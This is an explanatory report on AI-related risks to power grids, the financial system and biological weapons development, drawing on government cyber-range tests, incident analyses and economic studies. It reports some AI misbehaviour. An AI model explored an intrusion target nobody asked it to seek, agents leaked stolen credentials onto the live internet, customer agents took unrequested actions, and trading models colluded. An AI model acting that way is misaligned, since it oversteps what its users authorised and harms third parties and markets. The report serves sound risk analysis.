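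*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes the same restraint in its scenarios. In one, a leading state hacking unit prepares an attack on a large part of the US grid that it could launch in a future crisis. The unit wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without provoking "unequivocal retaliation", and about a million customers lose power. The losses would probably exceed SB 53's financial threshold if lost business counts, but the attack is far smaller than GovAI's.

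There is some evidence of such preparation. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had hidden inside the networks of US infrastructure companies, including some in energy, apparently so that it could disrupt their services in a conflict. China denies this. The group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. If the agencies are right, America's power supply depends partly on deterring China from attacking it, and that deterrence could fail in a war over Taiwan.

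Deterrence works less well on groups that have no country to retaliate against. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that terrorists and other small groups may be more willing to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation. Such groups lack the staff to run a hundred operations at once, but AI might make up for that. GovAI responds that an AI system able to help low-skilled attackers do $100 billion in damage through a grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. That is a sensible reason for developers to prioritize those other risks, but utilities would still face the grid attack.

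So the risk depends heavily on whether AI can coordinate the intrusions as well as carry them out. Agents are easy to copy and can pass information to one another, as they did with stolen account details in the UK test that spilled onto the live internet in July 2026. But in an attack on a hundred utilities, someone at any one of them could notice and warn the rest, and the attackers would need nearly all of their intrusions to stay hidden until the same hour.

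### What the models can do in tests

The UK's AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and take over. "The Last Ones" is a company network that requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. "Cooling Tower" is more relevant to a grid because it focuses on operational technology.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that this failure shows little about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the office-computer part of the network.

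A newer version of the same model passed that limit about a month later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Before Mythos, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend.

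Both ranges were easier to attack than a real network in important ways. The model started inside a network that nobody was defending, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. Real intruders have to get in first, and in Ukraine they had to stay hidden for months.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the simulated network. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the offices of a research company and contains no power equipment. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer Astra model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

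AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection. Security software was running, but no human or AI team responded to its alerts. A mistake in the network's router also let the models skip a stage they were meant to complete. But AISI thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. At $168 a run, attacks on a hundred such networks would cost under $17,000, so computing costs are unlikely to stop anyone.

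In tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, frontier models broke into industrial control networks and manipulated physical equipment in just over 16 minutes, according to Daws (2026) in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*. SecurityWeek's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) reports that the models did not know the systems beforehand. Unfamiliar equipment has long protected utilities by forcing attackers to spend weeks with technical manuals. If models can work out how the equipment operates in minutes, that protection is much weaker than it was in 2015.

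In a separate Booz Allen test on a defended office network, only Claude Mythos got all the way from first access to full control. The firm had deliberately given the models no supporting software. Once it did, its threat ranking of the models disappeared, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Access to the single best model may therefore matter less than such rankings suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering new ones.

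Planning an attack is closer to the coordination that GovAI identified as the limit. Frenos, an industrial security company, gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, and the best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2%.

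Frenos, which sells protection against such attacks, did not name the models, so outsiders can't check the ranking. The models only wrote plans, and a plan that satisfies a grader may fail at a real substation. No test described here required a model to attack dozens of defended sites at the same time and keep them out of service.

### Two intrusions outside the laboratory

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into several Mexican government organisations. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The industrial security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written, and described the attack in *AI in the Breach*.

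The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server connected to the industrial side, though nobody had asked it to look for one. The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target, researched the manufacturer's documentation and tried long lists of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the controls.

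A password stopped the intrusion, so ordinary precautions still work against AI-assisted hackers. But without AI, this attacker might have copied the government records and left without noticing that the utility's pumps were within reach. Dragos concluded that the models contributed no new industrial attack techniques and mainly cut days or weeks of work to hours. The firm had not seen a real case of AI agents disrupting infrastructure by themselves.

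The other intrusion did stop a power station. The Telegraph reported in 2026 that a British plant shut down for four days after hackers backed by Iran broke into it. The country's wider electricity supply was unaffected. The Washington Free Beacon's opinion article *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* described the plant as "relatively minor" and the break-in as "relatively unsophisticated".

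There is no public evidence that AI played a part in the British attack. The suggestion that it did arose because a wave of attacks on American water systems began at about the same time, and US officials said hackers in those attacks were using an AI-written script against a common industrial device. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* quotes a security specialist who had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Even if he is right, the group may not have used the same tool in both countries, and investigators have not said which devices the hackers reached at the plant.

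The American attacks are better evidence about AI, and their effects were small. In some towns the water pressure changed and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

Defenders can use the same models. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude rehearse attacks on a model water plant. According to Anthropic, they estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours with Claude instead of several weeks. A utility that rehearses an attack still has to find the money to fix the weaknesses it finds. Defenders also have trouble coordinating. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* criticises how federal agencies have worked together even in smaller incidents.

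### Thirty-five years of warnings

Sceptics point out that people have been predicting this disaster for decades. In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012. HotAir's *Why a power grid attack is a nightmare scenario* (2016) reposted a warning that hackers who disabled 100 well-chosen generators could leave parts of the north-east without power for weeks. Cybersecurity experts and industry executives called such warnings alarmist at the time, but the Council on Foreign Relations thought security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker.

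As of March 2026, the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its power grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). But the acting undersecretary of energy told McDonnell that the danger was growing, because expanding the grid to power AI gives attackers more targets.

Thirty-five years without a catastrophic attack are strong evidence against claims that disaster is imminent, but they barely help distinguish an annual risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. If the chance of such an attack had been 10% every year, the probability of 35 years without one would have been only 2.5%, so anyone who thought the danger was that high was almost certainly wrong. At 1% a year, the probability would have been 70%, and at 0.1%, 97%. Given the stakes GovAI describes, either of these lower risks might justify considerable expense.

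The calculation also depends on the yearly chance staying the same. Few people had the skills to attack a grid in those years, and most of them worked for governments that feared retaliation. AI makes those skills less scarce but leaves governments' fear of retaliation roughly unchanged.

Some of the new warnings are easier to check than others. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton said that it was only a matter of time before AI caused its own Chernobyl (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He gave no date, so his prediction can't be proved false. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the GCHQ spy agency, was more specific that month. It judged a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028 (The Straits Times, 2026, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure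 within two years*).

That forecast could prove false, but it doesn't require anything as severe as a national blackout. It would come true if criminals locked a water company's billing system and demanded a ransom. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that AI can now find and exploit on a far greater scale.

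### Blackouts without an attacker

The largest blackouts on record were accidents or equipment failures. In April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds after voltages rose out of control. Investigators found no cyberattack, though many people had suspected hackers. In November 2026, Microsoft, several banks and the US aviation authority suffered failures within days of each other. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence of a link or of malice. President Trump blamed the grounding of flights on the failure of "very, very old equipment".

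AI that helps run a power grid could contribute to an accident. A forecasting model that badly underestimates demand on an unusual day could leave operators short of reserves. If AI software controlled equipment directly, a mistake could take effect before anyone noticed it. Utility Dive describes a US Energy Department report on a related danger, in which someone tampers with the data that an AI system learns from. The system might then misjudge what normal operation looks like, or fail to warn that a worn machine needs maintenance. A failure caused by this kind of attack could look exactly like an accident.

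AI also affects the grid by using electricity. Training a large model can make a data centre's demand swing sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together. In *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports fears that criminals could hijack cloud accounts to create such swings on purpose.

A disturbance of this kind has already happened without an attack. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power at almost the same moment. The grid suddenly lost around 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Operators had to cut generation quickly to stop the voltage from rising too far, and no customers lost power. The protective equipment at each data centre worked as designed, but the combined effect disturbed the grid because all the sites switched at once. Testing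 a model's hacking ability would not have revealed this problem, which has to be addressed through the rules for connecting large customers to the grid.

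## Could AI disrupt the financial system?

The data centres in Virginia disturbed the grid because about 60 of them took the same sensible precaution at once. Similarly, a bank can protect itself in an emergency by holding back payments, but if every bank does this, nobody gets paid.

This is systemic risk in the financial sense. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces one standard definition to research on the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. A large loss alone does not meet that definition. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The theft exceeded the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but the exchange stayed open and the banking system carried on as usual.

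People who say that AI could disrupt the financial system may mean any of four things. Hackers could use it to disable a bank or payment network. A supplier that many banks share could fail. AI traders at many firms could all sell at once. Or fraud and false news could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. In the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Financial Policy Committee treated cyber risk as the most immediate concern. It described AI's other possible effects on stability, including those on trading and payments, as "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative".

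### An attack on a bank or payment network

The damage depends on what the hackers do once they are inside. If they steal customers' data, the bank faces lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but other banks can carry on. If they shut down the bank's computers, it can't pay anyone. If they alter its records, it may not know whom to pay or how much, and recovery could take far longer.

When a bank can't make its payments, it soon causes problems for other banks. American banks settle large payments through Fedwire, a network run by the Federal Reserve, using money in their accounts there. Suppose a bank starts the day with $5 billion in its account and expects to receive $20 billion and pay out $22 billion. If hackers disable a bank that owes it $8 billion, it has only $17 billion available. It must borrow the other $5 billion or delay some of its payments. If it delays them, the banks waiting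 for that money can face the same problem.

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Federal Reserve economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) used Fedwire records to estimate how far this would spread. They assumed that one of the five most active banks could receive payments for a day but not send any, so money piled up there. They counted another bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day far enough below their usual level. Only 6% of institutions were impaired, but they included some very large banks and held 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the impaired share of the network at 31%.

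They also varied the attack:

| Scenario | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| One top-five bank sends no payments for a day | Banks holding 38% of assets impaired (31% of the network in the 2022 version) |
| The attack lasts five days | Other banks' average total shortfall grows from $122 billion to $1 trillion |
| Other banks hoard cash in response | Missed payments can exceed 2.5 times a day's US economic output |
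| A technology supplier to several large and medium-sized banks fails | Banks holding 60% of assets impaired |

An impaired bank in this model is short of cash but not necessarily bankrupt. The economists assumed that the attack had succeeded, so they estimated how much damage it could do but not how likely it is. The simulation does not involve AI.

The economists simulated the failure of a group of American banks with less than $10 billion each in assets. On 9% of days, this was enough to impair at least one of the largest institutions. When they added American branches of foreign banks of that size, the figure rose to 72%. Small banks tend to have fewer security staff than large ones, but attacking many of them at once has required a lot of skilled hackers. AI could reduce the number needed, although the attackers would have to keep nearly all the intrusions hidden until the same moment,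 as they would in an attack on a hundred utilities.

The simulation's main scenario also leaves out any rescue. The economists Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft studied a real multi-day attack that stopped clients of an American technology supplier from sending payments over Fedwire. Other banks received less money than they expected, as they would in the simulation. Some drew on their reserves, smaller ones borrowed from the Federal Reserve and larger ones borrowed in the market, and the disruption spread no further.

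A rescue could be harder if an attack came during a market panic. In a follow-up study, *When It Rains, It Pours*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) estimated that a cyberattack on a top-five bank in late February or early March 2020, as markets panicked about Covid, would have done about 50% more damage than at other times that year. The estimated impact fell once the Federal Reserve began supplying large amounts of money. Eisenbach and colleagues also noted that no cyberattack had ever caused a systemic crisis.

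Central-bank lending works best when banks are short of cash. It can't restore a ledger that hackers have corrupted, so banks also need clean copies of their data and working systems to use them on. The Bank of England is considering whether some critical systems need a way to be rebuilt from scratch in an isolated environment, or a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service.

### Bank chiefs at the Treasury

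On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend.

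Regulators classify all the summoned banks as systemically important. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk, not the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television but made it sound less dramatic. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), quotes him as saying that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent went through the cyber risks "to make sure that they were aware of them".

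The meeting is evidence that senior officials took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that the danger was real. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. That would threaten individual accounts before the payment system. Bessent later said "You should" when asked whether Americans should worry about AI being used to hack their bank accounts (Miami Herald, *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*).

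Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported in June that threats to the Federal Reserve's payment systems helped prompt Bessent's concern about AI. Fedwire, one of those systems, carried more than $3 trillion a day in 2020, about half of it from five banks. An attack on the network itself would therefore be worse than an attack on any one of its users.

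By late October, banks had seen no evidence that hackers had used AI to reach customers' money. But they were planning how to protect accounts, reassure customers and stay open if a large attack came, according to *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026). Regulators require banks to do such planning, so it doesn't show that bankers expect a catastrophe.

### Repairs that cause outages

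AI is finding software flaws much faster than people did, which leaves developers with more to fix. Mozilla repaired 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month of 2026, about 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, usually discloses fewer than five flaws a month in its products, but in May it disclosed 26, most of which AI had found.

Each repair is a small risk for a bank. Staff have to find out which systems contain the flaw, test the new code, and install it on machines that customers are using. Some of those machines run decades-old software that nobody fully understands. The bank has to work quickly because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw is. If staff cut the testing short, the new code may conflict with another program and stop both from working.

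Suppose one change in a thousand causes a serious outage. A bank that makes 100 urgent changes a year can expect one such outage per decade. At 1,000 changes a year, it can expect one every year, even if its staff are as careful as before. They will probably be less careful if they have ten times as much to do.

The Bank of England expects more errors and disruption even in the best of its three scenarios, where banks and their suppliers repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, because the constant changes still cause incidents. In the middle scenario, large firms cope, but failures at shared suppliers hit several institutions at once. In the worst, unrepaired flaws pile up, hackers exploit the same ones at many firms, and the disruption reaches payments and trading. The Bank gave no probabilities for the three scenarios.

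Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attacker had caused any of them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's failure to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found.

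That is one confirmed case out of five, and it did not involve a bank. The JPMorgan outage may have had an ordinary cause, as most outages do. The episode is poor evidence that AI is already destabilising finance, but it shows that AI can contribute to an outage without attacking anything.

### Many banks, few suppliers

A bad software repair at one bank mainly affects that bank, but one at a company that supplies hundreds of banks affects them all at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty update meant to help its software recognise new kinds of attack. About 8.5 million of the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

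The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, including a little over $1 billion for banks. No bank failed, and the main stock markets stayed open. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers had crashed, and the cause was known within hours. A hacker who deliberately corrupted the same update would have had good reason to hide the cause and make the repair harder.

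Banks now also depend on outside companies for AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI. The three most-used cloud providers accounted for 73% of all the cloud providers firms named, and the three most-used model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers. Only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions, so a bank that lost its AI supplier could probably have relied on its staff in most cases. That will become harder if banks cut those staff or hand more of their core work to AI.

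A shared model can also fail without going offline. Hacker and colleagues argue that if hundreds of firms build on one model, a flaw in it becomes a flaw in all their products. A bank may have no way of knowing about the flaw. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and that customers may never hear about the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when several companies' products interact.

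Governments can cause a supply failure too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers that had built services around them lost access for more than two weeks. Banks that use frontier models to find flaws in their own systems would be especially exposed to such a withdrawal, and the Bank of England counts reliance on a few AI companies for defence as a possible new source of risk. Supporters of emergency powers to shut down a dangerous model therefore need to consider who would be relying on it.

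Several official bodies have reached similar conclusions about suppliers. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers among AI's main vulnerabilities. A year later it found that most regulators were still at an early stage of monitoring this and lacked good data. In June 2026 it began consulting on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also emphasised shared suppliers in its May 2026 analysis of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

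In early 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called for stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks and wanted the government to bring the main AI and cloud suppliers under direct financial oversight by the end of the year. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the accusation on the Bank's behalf but accepted the value of stress tests. When she wrote in April, the government had not yet designated any suppliers for this oversight.

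### Traders that react alike

Computers do much of the world's trading and have already caused a sudden crash. On May 6, 2010, a fund manager started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the American stock market. According to the official investigation, the program set its selling speed by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster.

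The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%. A safety mechanism at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and within about half an hour most share prices were back near their earlier levels. The flash crash, as traders now call it, was frightening, but no bank failed and it did not become a systemic crisis.

A fall in prices becomes systemic when the owners of the assets have borrowed heavily. A hedge fund that buys $100 million of shares with $10 million of its own money loses half that stake if prices fall by 5%. Its lenders then demand more collateral, so it sells shares, which lowers prices further and puts other borrowers in the same position. British pension funds got into a similar spiral with government bonds in 2022, after their managers had all adopted similar strategies without using AI. The Bank of England had to buy about £19 billion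 of bonds to stop the spiral.

Exchanges have strengthened their rules for halting trading since 2010. If the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day, all American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. A pause gives people time to notice a mistake and look for bargains, but it helps less if trading programs keep selling when the market reopens. Bond and currency markets have no equivalent market-wide halt.

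In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models herd. They gave models a task from an earlier experiment with finance professionals. Each trader in turn sees the price and all previous trades, receives a private and sometimes misleading clue about what an asset is worth, and decides whether to buy, sell or wait. A trader who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding.

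The models relied mostly on their own clues and made more rational choices than the professionals had. AI advice might therefore lead to fewer bubbles. But the economists could get the models to herd when copying others was profitable, by explicitly telling them to maximise profit.

The experiment leaves out regulators' greatest worry, that many firms' models could all sell at once without copying one another. Each trader in the experiment received a separate clue, whereas models at a hundred real firms would receive the same news at the same moment, and many would have been trained on much the same data. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira simulated a stock market in which language models traded with one another. The models followed whatever strategy he assigned them, and he warned that similar instructions could produce correlated trading. It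 may therefore matter as much that firms give their models different instructions as that they use different models.

Researchers have also found that AI traders can collude. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) made language models the sellers in a simulated auction where buyers and sellers post offers continuously, much as on a stock exchange. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and some models colluded more readily than others. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji used simpler learning programs that could not communicate. These programs still learned to trade less aggressively against each other and earned more than they would have under competition.

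Collusion of this kind cheats other investors and makes prices less informative. It could also make a market more fragile, but neither experiment produced a crash, and it is mainly a problem for the authorities that police trading.

The Bank of England found that trading firms in 2026 use the more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, writing code and monitoring, and seldom let them trade alone. Breeden saw no use of advanced AI in finance that posed a systemic risk yet, but she expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". The Bank is working with other central banks on a simulated market where they can watch language models manage portfolios. At the Jackson Hole conference in August, the economist Markus Brunnermeier urged regulators to get ahead of such risks (Crosman, 2026, *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole*).

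### Rumours, fraud and automatic withdrawals

A bank lends out most of the money customers deposit, often for years, but promises to return deposits on demand. It can keep that promise only while most customers leave their money in the bank. If enough of them fear for their savings, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the bank has to sell assets at a loss to pay them. A false rumour can therefore ruin a sound bank.

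Phones have made bank runs much faster. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and by the next morning had asked for another $100 billion. Together, these withdrawals and requests came to about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on March 10. The customers were right to worry, since the bank had lost heavily on its bonds and most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full.

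False news alone has usually done less damage. In May 2019, rumours on WhatsApp sent customers of Britain's Metro Bank to its branches to empty their safe-deposit boxes, but the bank survived. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. American share prices dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after officials denied the story.

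A false rumour about a bank is harder to disprove quickly than a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, because depositors can't inspect the bank's loans. In a 2025 study, two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, showed 500 customers AI-generated rumours about a bank, and about 60% said they would at least consider moving their money. The firms estimated that £10 of advertising for such rumours might shift up to £1 million in deposits. That estimate relies on what people said they would do, and moving a current account takes more effort than answering a survey. The study is stronger evidence that false rumours are cheap to make than that they would cause a bank run.

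Fraud is a much more common harm but less likely to spread. When Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake video call, the loss fell on Arup. Fraud would threaten the system if it became so common that banks could no longer trust payment instructions and delayed genuine payments to check them. The FBI reported $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, which is painful for the victims but tiny beside the $3 trillion that moves through Fedwire each day.

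Deposit insurance is the main defence against panic. The American government guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households gain nothing by withdrawing their money in a panic. Central banks can also lend against a sound bank's assets until the panic passes, and the Federal Reserve set up a new programme for such loans after Silicon Valley Bank failed. These defences work the same way whether a person or AI wrote the rumour that started the panic.

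These safeguards would work less well against a run that wasn't driven by fear. Some customers now give AI agents the passwords to their bank accounts, and a few agents appear to have taken actions that the customers hadn't requested. Mills reported one economist's suggestion that agents might set off a bank run by moving their users' cash to whichever account paid the most interest. Insurance would not stop such a run, because the money would be leaving for a better rate. A bank could keep the deposits by paying more interest, but many banks rely on customers who don't bother to move their money. If such customers became rare, banks with old loans at low rates could lose money quickly.

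For now this is only an idea. JPMorgan and other banks have begun blocking agents that log in with customers' passwords. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objected to treating customer-authorised agents as cyberattacks and thinks banks should instead let customers grant agents limited, revocable access. Payment systems also need rules for who is liable when an agent pays the wrong person. The Bank of England cites the IMF's point that AI systems work with probabilities, whereas payment systems must produce definite results.

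### Borrowing to build AI

Many warnings about AI and finance in 2026 are instead about the money that companies are borrowing to build data centres. The largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI this year, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If AI earns less than investors expect, share prices could fall sharply and some borrowers might be unable to repay.

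The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the November *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Both companies then look healthier than they would if outside customers were paying, and trouble at one quickly spreads to the other.

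A crash of this kind would resemble the collapse of earlier investment booms in railways and telephone networks. It could happen even if every AI model were safe, and a law that made developers test for hacking ability or publish safety plans would not reduce the debt. The borrowing is therefore not a reason to regulate dangerous models. Bank supervisors are better placed to act, because they can limit how much lenders stand to lose.

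The two could still make each other worse. An attack on a large bank does more damage when markets are already under strain, as Eisenbach and colleagues found for March 2020, and a collapse in AI investment would cause that kind of strain. Investors have lent on the assumption that AI will spread quickly, so a sudden ban on new models, however well justified on safety grounds, might make them stop lending.

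## Does AI make biological and chemical weapons easier to build?

Researchers have tested the weapons scenario more directly than the other two. Since 2024, several teams have run experiments on how much AI helps, and the results depend heavily on the task. On written tests of laboratory problem-solving, the best models outscore most virologists and greatly improve the answers of people with no training. In the largest trial in a real laboratory, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices without it, but the trial used models from mid-2025.

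### How researchers measure uplift

A typical trial randomly splits people with similar backgrounds into two groups. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other has only the internet. Both get the same task and time limit, and judges score the results without knowing who had AI. The difference in scores between the groups is the uplift. Without the internet-only group, an alarmingly good plan would prove little, because its author might have found everything in it with a search engine.

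The internet-only group has become harder to arrange because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and researchers have to block those as well.

The choice of task matters even more. In many trials, participants write a plan that nobody carries out, so experts have to guess whether it would have worked. A multiple-choice test has definite answers but covers one small problem at a time. Laboratory work gives the firmest results because the outcome, such as whether cells survive, doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But it takes months, costs a lot and has to use harmless substitutes for anything dangerous.

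### The trials of 2024

In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, published a study in which small teams planned a biological attack. Some teams had a language model as well as the internet. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and the researchers found that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". With only 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, give the result as p = 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

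OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one biology course. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift" and the finding inconclusive. Gary Marcus objected that the correction was too strict and hid a real gain for the biologists.

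In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to better research. Both studies tested models that are now far out of date.

### Models overtake the virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, covers practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out every true one. Four statements have 16 possible combinations and ten have 1,024, so guessing rarely works.

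Virologists averaged about 22% on the test. The best model at the time scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could not consult colleagues, and lost the whole mark for one mistake, so their low average doesn't mean that they usually get their own work wrong.

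Models have improved since then. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection places its own model among the leaders on the questions without images. Reflection cautions that the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, groups of about ten people spent two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%, roughly two and a half times as much. The exact ratio is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The result fell short of the level that Anthropic had linked to serious risk, but it was close enough that the company could not rule out the danger. Anthropic therefore applied stricter safeguards,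 called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution when it released the model in May 2025.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions. Active Site randomly chose 77 of them to get frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

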